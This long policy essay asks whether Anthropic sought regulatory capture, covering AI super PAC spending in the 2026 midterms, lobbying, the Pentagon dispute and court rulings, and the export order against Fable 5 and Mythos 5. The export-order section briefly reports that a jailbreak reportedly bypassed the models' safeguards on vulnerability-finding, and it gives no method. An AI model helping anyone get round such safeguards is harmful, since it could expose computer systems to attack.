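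By the end of the midterms, the filings accounted for about $76 million. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million, but this probably counts a $5 million transfer twice, because it credits Think Big with raising $5.5 million, and Transformer's *Think Big* shows that all but about $500,000 of that committee's money came from Leading the Future. The missing $60 million or more may be in Build American AI, or some of it may only have been promised, but outsiders have no way to check.

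The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent attacked one Democrat, Alex Bores. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission used shell companies to hide whom they were paying.

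### Public First Action and Anthropic's gifts

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, in response to it. Its main committees are Jobs and Democracy PAC, run by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Defending Our Values, run by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. A third super PAC, also called Public First, passes money to both, and the non-profit Public First Action backs all three.

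Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the group would work for transparency rules, chip export controls and targeted regulation of biological and cyber risks, and would oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The company denied that these policies were self-serving, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That is a fair point about transparency rules, but export controls would not bring Anthropic more scrutiny.

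Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic (2026) then stated that the group could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned this limit, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had reported that the money would back candidates.

The limit matters less than it seems, because money is interchangeable. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). By the end of September it had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. It could have taken all of that from other donors and kept its promise to Anthropic, but any Anthropic money it spent on policy work freed other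 donors' money for elections.

The same figures cast doubt on the common claim that Anthropic is the network's main funder. Citation Needed's *Public First*, for example, calls the network "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. If the non-profit's own total is right, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of its money by June and less than 40 percent after the second gift. The public doesn't know who gave the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls it ironic that a group demanding openness from AI companies would hide its own donors.

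Anthropic's staff gave separately from the company, and their money could be spent on elections. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to Transformer's *Public First*. Four other employees gave it about $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was supporting Bores in a primary on 23 June. Including smaller gifts to the other two committees, Amodei and his employees gave the network's super PACs about $3.4 million. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000.

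Anthropic employee Daniel Ziegler also provided most of the early money for Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that existed to support Bores. Transformer's *Dream NYC* attributes $290,000 of the first $402,510 to him.

| Source of money | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Under $500,000, including $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity | $40 million from Anthropic, for policy work only |
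| Founders, executives and staff | $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans | About $3.4 million from Amodei and other Anthropic staff |
| Donors the public cannot identify | Unknown, through Build American AI | More than $60 million by June 2026, through Public First Action |

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District. The Democratic primary in June 2026 became the most expensive fight between the two networks. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on all their primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores's race.

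Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. It attacked his AI legislation as "ideological", according to Common Dreams, while he campaigned on the law as an achievement. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*), and smaller groups brought the total spent in his favor to about $19 million.

Micah Lasher, whom neither network had supported, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

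Public First's side lost despite spending more than twice as much as its opponent. Leading the Future defeated the man it had attacked, but gained little on policy, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Its campaign may still discourage state legislators from sponsoring similar bills, because they now know that doing so could bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

### Other contests

In other races the advertising often had little to do with AI. Before the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups ran ads that promised to fight President Trump and only occasionally mentioned their industries (Fortune (2026)). Think Big spent $1.4 million there on Jesse Jackson Jr., who was trying to return to Congress. In Texas, meanwhile, its sister committee American Mission was spending only on Republicans. When voters don't hear about AI, their votes are poor evidence of what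 they think of AI regulation.

In Oklahoma, both networks supported Republican Senate candidate Kevin Hern. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists $808,341 from Public First's network, and Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists $252,901 from American Mission. It is unlikely that both expected him to vote their way on preemption, so at least one was probably buying goodwill from a likely winner.

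The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost.

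These were exceptions to a cautious strategy. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

A network can report a high win rate by backing safe candidates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined this tactic at Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Any win rate from the AI networks also needs to be split into safe and competitive races.

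### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic still spends much less on lobbying than the biggest technology companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) give quarterly figures for the five companies. Raw Story gives Alphabet's annual total, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* compares spending in 2025 with 2024.

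| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million (third quarter of 2025) | Rose in 2025 |
| Google | $3.6 million (third quarter of 2025) | Its parent, Alphabet, spent $16.6 million in 2025, up from about $14.8 million in 2024 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million (second quarter of 2026) | More than double a year earlier |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million (second quarter of 2026) | Rose in 2025 |
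| OpenAI | $1.2 million (second quarter of 2026) | Up almost 18 percent in three months |

Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, trade, online safety and other matters, so the table overstates their advantage on AI. Nvidia and OpenAI are closer comparisons, and Anthropic outspends both. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also have many lobbyists. In early 2026 Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86, together more than half of the 307 employed by six large technology companies (Fortune (2026)).

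### Capture or counterweight?

The campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center sees both networks as parts of one operation. Its paper *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI developers, executives and investors, and argues that money on this scale drowns out everybody else. The cryptocurrency industry set the precedent. An article that Rep. Lieu's office posted online credits that industry's election spending with a major law on stablecoins, digital coins with a fixed value.

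This is a good argument against American campaign finance law, but it is less useful for deciding whether Anthropic is capturing its regulators, because it treats donors with opposite aims as a single industry. Leading the Future's aims fit corrosive capture. If Public First Action's programme is capture, it would have to be entry-barrier capture, and most of it fits that description badly, since Anthropic wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

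Anthropic presents its gifts as a counterweight to groups opposing safeguards. In February it wrote that "vast resources" had gone to those groups, which was true at the time. Leading the Future had already reported more than $50 million, and Public First was just getting started. The argument for a counterweight was weaker by the second gift in July. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million without that gift, and the committees supporting Bores had just outspent Leading the Future in New York. Over the whole campaign, Public First's super PACs spent about $26.4 million, roughly 70 percent of Leading the Future's $37.6 million.

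The figures rule out one strong version of the accusation, that Anthropic's allies bought a friendly Congress, because Public First's super PACs put more than half of their election spending behind a candidate who lost. The figures are a much poorer guide to influence between elections. White argues that super PACs get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, and FEC records don't show when a legislator quietly drops or supports a bill.

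Anthropic's $40 million is even harder to trace, because it paid for public education and policy work. The company said in July that the donation was partly meant to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". Anthropic would call that informing the public, not fear-mongering as Sacks would. The size of the gifts doesn't show which description is right. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic takes in $40 million in a little over five hours, so it could afford them whatever its motive.

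## Relations with the second Trump administration

A company that had captured its regulators should get its way with them, or at least escape punishment. Between January 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration bought Anthropic's models, ordered every federal agency to stop using them, discussed working with the company on a newer model, and then issued an order that took that model's successors off the market for nearly three weeks.

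### An approved supplier with two conditions

Anthropic and the new administration disagreed from the start. In January 2025 Amodei went to the World Economic Forum in Davos instead of Trump's inauguration, and he opposed Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. Anthropic also hired several of Biden's former AI officials. Sacks saw the Davos trip and the hiring as signs that the company would not support Trump's agenda.

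Anthropic's government business grew anyway. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret projects. The agreements that Amodei listed in his October statement followed in July and August.

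Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial product. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the Pentagon's suppliers to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Anthropic always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce these limits.

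By September 2025 Anthropic's rules on surveillance had also caused friction over work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In October Sacks publicly accused the company of regulatory capture. Amodei met administration officials and several senators in December to try to repair relations, but by then a more serious argument had begun at the Pentagon.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

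In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Amodei defended the two prohibitions on different grounds in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A more reliable model could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but the surveillance objection is closer to making policy, because Anthropic was using a contract to fill what it saw as a gap in the law.

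The Pentagon's complaint that a supplier wanted to decide what the military could do has some force, because needing a company's permission during an operation is a good reason to find another supplier. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either limit.

Anthropic's questions about a military operation also worried the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to press reports, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the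 Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of its technology.

Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits on use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would treat the company as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential.

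Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts the supplier's use in defence work. He went further, forbidding anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

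OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". He told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had kept to its limits, and had supported AI regulation.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon based the designation on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It lost one case and won the other.

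| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job |
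| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force, with a rehearing request pending |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it. She found that the Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. In the memo, Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

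The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and within a week Michael was writing only about the risk of the company tampering with a future version. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

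The D.C. Circuit found that remaining risk sufficient. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He accepted that the company had noble intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

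Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open refusal to sell its product for certain purposes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, raises a related concern that contractors can no longer be sure what makes them a risk.

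The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Katsas said the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defence contractor, whereas the D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The Pentagon may have had a legitimate reason to change suppliers and still have joined in punishing Anthropic for speaking out.

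Neither judge found that Anthropic lost its contracts because it lobbied for AI rules. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the exclusion was "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Amodei's memo is therefore weak evidence on this point, though it shows what he believed at the time.

Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can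 meanwhile keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Other agencies may use Claude but don't have to. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described the Pentagon's switch to other models as nearly complete, and officials have since said that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, four technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Even if those employees believed Anthropic was using government to crush their companies, they were evidently more worried about the Pentagon's methods.

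### Mythos and the return to the White House

On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that used its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defend computer systems. The model's ability to find software flaws made it valuable to any government protecting its networks, but alarming if an enemy obtained it. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use it.

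The next day, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names the same three judges who would rule in September. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against a court's interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, and sided with the military.

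Other parts of the government were seeking to work with Anthropic. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive". According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was telling a court at the time that it could not trust Anthropic.

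In June, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government access to AI models before their release. This was a change for his administration, which had mostly treated warnings about frontier AI as an excuse for regulation, and it is probably the best federal evidence for the claim that fear of AI moves policy. Anthropic had told officials about the danger, and policy moved closer to the company's position. But officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, because government agencies were using Mythos and could see what it did.

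The order also gave Anthropic much less than it wanted. The company's June framework would have made outside testing compulsory for every large developer, but the order made it voluntary. Rivals could decline, so the scheme is a poor tool for raising their costs.

### The order against Fable 5

On 10 June, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department stopped the company from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.

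Commerce used export controls rather than ordering a complete shutdown. American law can treat sharing sensitive technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Fortune (2026) reported that the order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

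The government cited national security, and a US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but the detailed reasons come from other sources. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. The risk analysis company RANE (2026) relays a more alarming account, in which Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5, and the White House feared that China could gain access.

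If that account is right, the warning came from one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, and the government had a specific reason to act, even if its remedy was very broad. Under either version, the intervention is hard to explain as a repeat of the Pentagon quarrel, because the stated concern was a weakness in the product, not the company's politics. Still, an administration on friendlier terms with Anthropic might have contacted the company before intervening.

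Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, under an agreement that *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes. The episode complicates both sides of the capture argument. Anthropic had long said that such models were dangerous and that export controls were a good way to keep AI from China. When officials acted on both ideas, Anthropic was the company that lost sales.

### The August framework

In August the administration followed the June order with a framework that it did not publish, and smaller AI labs complained about it. Their complaint is directly relevant to entry-barrier capture.

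A voluntary arrangement can favour large labs even if nobody intends it to. Anthropic already had security clearances, employees who dealt with national security agencies, and regular contact with senior officials. A startup would have to build all this from scratch. If government buyers or large companies treated participation as proof that a model was safe, a lab outside the arrangement would lose business even though it had broken no law.

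Secrecy makes this worse because a small lab cannot prepare for terms it has not seen, and the public cannot check whether those terms follow from a security risk or from a large company's existing practice. Some secrecy is reasonable, since officials would not want to publish the exact tests they use for cyberweapons. But the government could, without helping attackers, publish who is eligible, how it treats labs that stay out, and how a lab can appeal.

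None of this shows that the framework gave large labs control over policy. An accuser would need evidence that the labs wrote terms that officials then adopted, or that a lab faced real consequences for refusing to take part. The accuser would also need to explain why the charge applies to Anthropic in particular, since OpenAI and Google would have the same advantages over a startup. While the text remains unpublished, the smaller labs' suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and the administration could do more than Anthropic to settle it.

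### A dinner, an accord and a subpoena

Amodei had dinner with Trump at the White House on 27 September, two days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, took the invitation as a sign that relations were improving. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down two weeks earlier, so the dinner gave him an unusual chance to persuade the person who could do most to make that happen.

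Amodei does not seem to have persuaded Trump to adopt the safeguards he wanted. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* notes that Trump had rejected them. Hours before the dinner, Trump said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'", according to Constantin's *Let's go and let's win* (2026).

Two days later, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

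The accord uses some of Amodei's vocabulary but includes little of his pacing plan, whose final step was agreements between democracies and authoritarian governments. Within days of signing it, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A promise by large companies to police themselves also looks more like corrosive capture than an entry barrier, since it costs startups nothing and lets the government appear to have acted without imposing any binding rule.

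Despite improved relations with the administration, Anthropic faced an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the inquiry, which began over the summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

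The FTC's inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, and it is harder to dismiss as revenge on Anthropic because it also covers OpenAI. It might produce better evidence about the capture charge than anything so far, since internal records of safety incidents could show whether Anthropic's employees found its models as worrying as the company told the public. Those records would be less useful for judging Anthropic's lobbying, which the FTC is not reported to have asked about.

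### How much influence did Anthropic have?

Anthropic was useful to the administration for most of this period but seldom changed its AI policies, which counts against the claim that the company had captured its regulators. Anthropic opposed efforts to override state laws without a strong federal standard, but Trump signed an order against state laws. It asked to keep two limits on military use and lost its place at the Pentagon. It also asked for compulsory testing, but got voluntary access and a voluntary accord.

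Anthropic may have had more sympathetic listeners under Biden. It hired former Biden officials, the kind of revolving door that scholars of regulatory capture look for, because officials may treat a company gently if they hope to work there. But most of the rules at issue came later, and by the time those officials joined Anthropic, their party had lost the White House. Anthropic also recruited former Trump officials, and they didn't prevent the break in February.

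The Pentagon dispute counts against any version of the charge in which Anthropic already had the federal government on its side. It does not clear the company of trying to shape rules in its own favour, because a strategy can fail, and Sacks thought the company's strategy was aimed mainly at the states.

Anthropic's leverage came mainly from Mythos. Officials who had just banned the company's products invited Amodei back because they wanted the model, and lobbying could not have achieved this so quickly. This influence could turn into capture if the government came to rely on a few labs to tell it which models were dangerous and how to test them. A regulator with its own experts and computers would be much harder to mislead. For now, each side seems to depend on the other, since the government needs Anthropic's models and Anthropic has learned that the Commerce Department can shut them down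 with one letter.

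## Why Anthropic rather than OpenAI or Google

Sacks's accusation in October 2025 named only Anthropic. Yet OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing is the classic barrier to entry, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework did not ask for it. Google is larger than either company and could have afforded to comply with almost any rule Congress wrote.

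The charge is older and used to be broader. In May 2023 The Economist published *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape*. Later that year the libertarian magazine Reason raised the concern that a few companies with a huge head start would benefit from rules written with their help, and mentioned Altman in particular. Critics on the left were suspicious too. In *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, West of the AI Now Institute observed that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation, for example by limiting them to models above a certain threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

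Sacks belonged to this group. Kahn (2026) recalls in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that Sacks repeatedly warned on his podcast in 2023 that the leading labs would push for rules only they could meet. In July 2024 JD Vance, then a senator, also worried about rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents". The question is why a charge against all the leading labs had narrowed to Anthropic by 2025.

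### Five companies compared

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Ten-year moratorium on state laws (2025) | Public warnings of catastrophe | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then narrowly favoured it | Endorsed it | Opposed it | Frequent and specific | Openly disagreed with it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not back it | Had already asked for relief from state laws | Strong in 2023 and again from July 2026 | Its president gave heavily to Trump's super PAC |
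| Google | Opposed it | Did not back it | Lobbied for it | Occasional, mostly from the heads of DeepMind | Attended White House events |
| Meta | Opposed it | Did not back it | Lobbied for it | Its chief AI scientist dismissed them | Hired and promoted Trump allies |
| Microsoft | Took no prominent position | Did not back it | Lobbied for it | Rare | Attended White House events |

Nolan reported that Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) describes how OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI bills, after Altman had begged for regulation for years. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft pressed the Senate to pass the moratorium.

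If any of this was regulatory capture, the other four companies were attempting the corrosive kind, which weakens regulation. Sacks also wanted to stop the states from regulating AI, so he had no reason to complain about their efforts.

Meta's case shows how much a company's current position on regulation mattered. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that complying with new internet rules "just might be harder for a smaller company getting started", a remark quoted in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). He came close to admitting that regulation would help Facebook. But by 2025 Meta was fighting AI rules, and the people who feared capture said little about it.

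### Explanations that bear on whether the charge is true

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic broke with the industry over state AI laws, which were the subject of Sacks's complaint. This is also relevant to whether he was right, because the charge of regulatory capture requires that Anthropic sought regulation. But it explains why he was annoyed better than why he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, since Anthropic had helped to weaken SB 1047, and SB 53 spares small companies its heaviest duties.

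In 2026 OpenAI adopted much of the same agenda. Its June blueprint for a federal law would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* reports that the company was also pushing key states to pass uniform laws that would amount to a national framework. In 2025 Krishnan had accused safety groups of a similar strategy, using California to regulate the whole country.

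Amodei's public warnings made him the obvious target for an accusation of fear-mongering. In November 2025, Reason (2025) attacked his predictions of job losses, arguing that they assumed a fixed amount of work in the economy. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper told him that some people called his warnings "safety theater" and good for business, Amodei replied that Anthropic would not always be right but was "calling it as best we can".

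Other companies' leaders had warned of the same dangers. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei just kept repeating the warning, and how often he repeated it doesn't show whether he exaggerated.

Some of the anger was about the warnings' effect on public opinion, regardless of whether they were accurate. Kahn reports that in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so increasing opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that the public's hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

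Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its members came to see AI as a neglected danger. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a group house before Anthropic existed with Holden Karnofsky, whose philanthropy promoted the movement. Daniela married Karnofsky in 2017. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's early employees came from the movement.

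Neuron Makers says that Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype and then funded research on existential risk, led an early $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested.

Most of this is only guilt by association. Sharing a house with a philanthropist isn't evidence of a plan to hurt competitors. Moskovitz's money matters more. He is the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits and was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Some AI safety groups lobby for regulation. A donor who funds such groups and owns part of a company their proposals might help has a conflict of interest, whatever he intends.

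Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, reduced the conflict of interest in early 2025 by moving their Anthropic shares into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shares will fund more advocacy. Moskovitz also says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which would be an unusual position for someone trying to raise the value of his shares. He had also donated to OpenAI in its early years, so his connection to Anthropic distinguishes it from OpenAI less clearly than critics suggest.

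### Explanations that bear mainly on the choice of target

Dario Amodei made his "feudal warlord" remark about Trump in a since-deleted Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris. Daniela Amodei donated to Harris's campaign and had worked for Hillary Clinton early in her career. In March 2025, Anthropic took its legal work away from the law firms Skadden and Latham & Watkins after they settled with Trump. Dario Amodei reportedly told employees that he would not work with firms that gave in to an attack on the rule of law.

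Then there were the former Biden officials. Kahn lists

- Ben Buchanan, who helped design Biden's "diffusion rule" on AI chip exports;
- Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute;
- Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council.

Buchanan's case has some bearing on the charge of regulatory capture, because he helped write export controls and then joined a company that wanted strict ones. But Trump scrapped the diffusion rule, and hiring its architect was a poor way to win over his administration.

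Anthropic later recruited Republicans, including Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, and hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm reputed to be well connected in Trump's circle. Kahn thought these steps might be inadequate and come too late.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also worked on Democratic campaigns, but he had since become known for fighting regulation on behalf of cryptocurrency and technology companies, which won him admirers among people close to Trump. His reception suggests that Trump's advisers cared more about a person's record on regulation than about past party ties.

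Anthropic's rivals courted the White House. Meta had more to fear from Trump than Anthropic did, since he had once threatened Zuckerberg with life imprisonment. Zuckerberg gave $1 million to the inauguration fund, put the Trump loyalist Dana White on Meta's board and promoted a Republican to run its global affairs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became the largest single donor to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Leaders of the other major technology companies attended a White House dinner in September 2025, but Amodei did not.

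In the memo he wrote during the Pentagon dispute, Amodei blamed flattery and donations for the difference in treatment, and Kahn thinks he was probably right. But such efforts did not stop the federal antitrust case against Meta from going ahead.

**The accusers' investments.** In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks had kept while in office, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Many startups would benefit from light regulation and free models. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks gave the examples of the AI company Thinking Machines and the programming startup Cursor, which had both built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Sacks and Krishnan had also worked at Twitter for Musk, Anthropic's competitor, and Kahn traces Sacks's complaint about "woke AI" to Musk.

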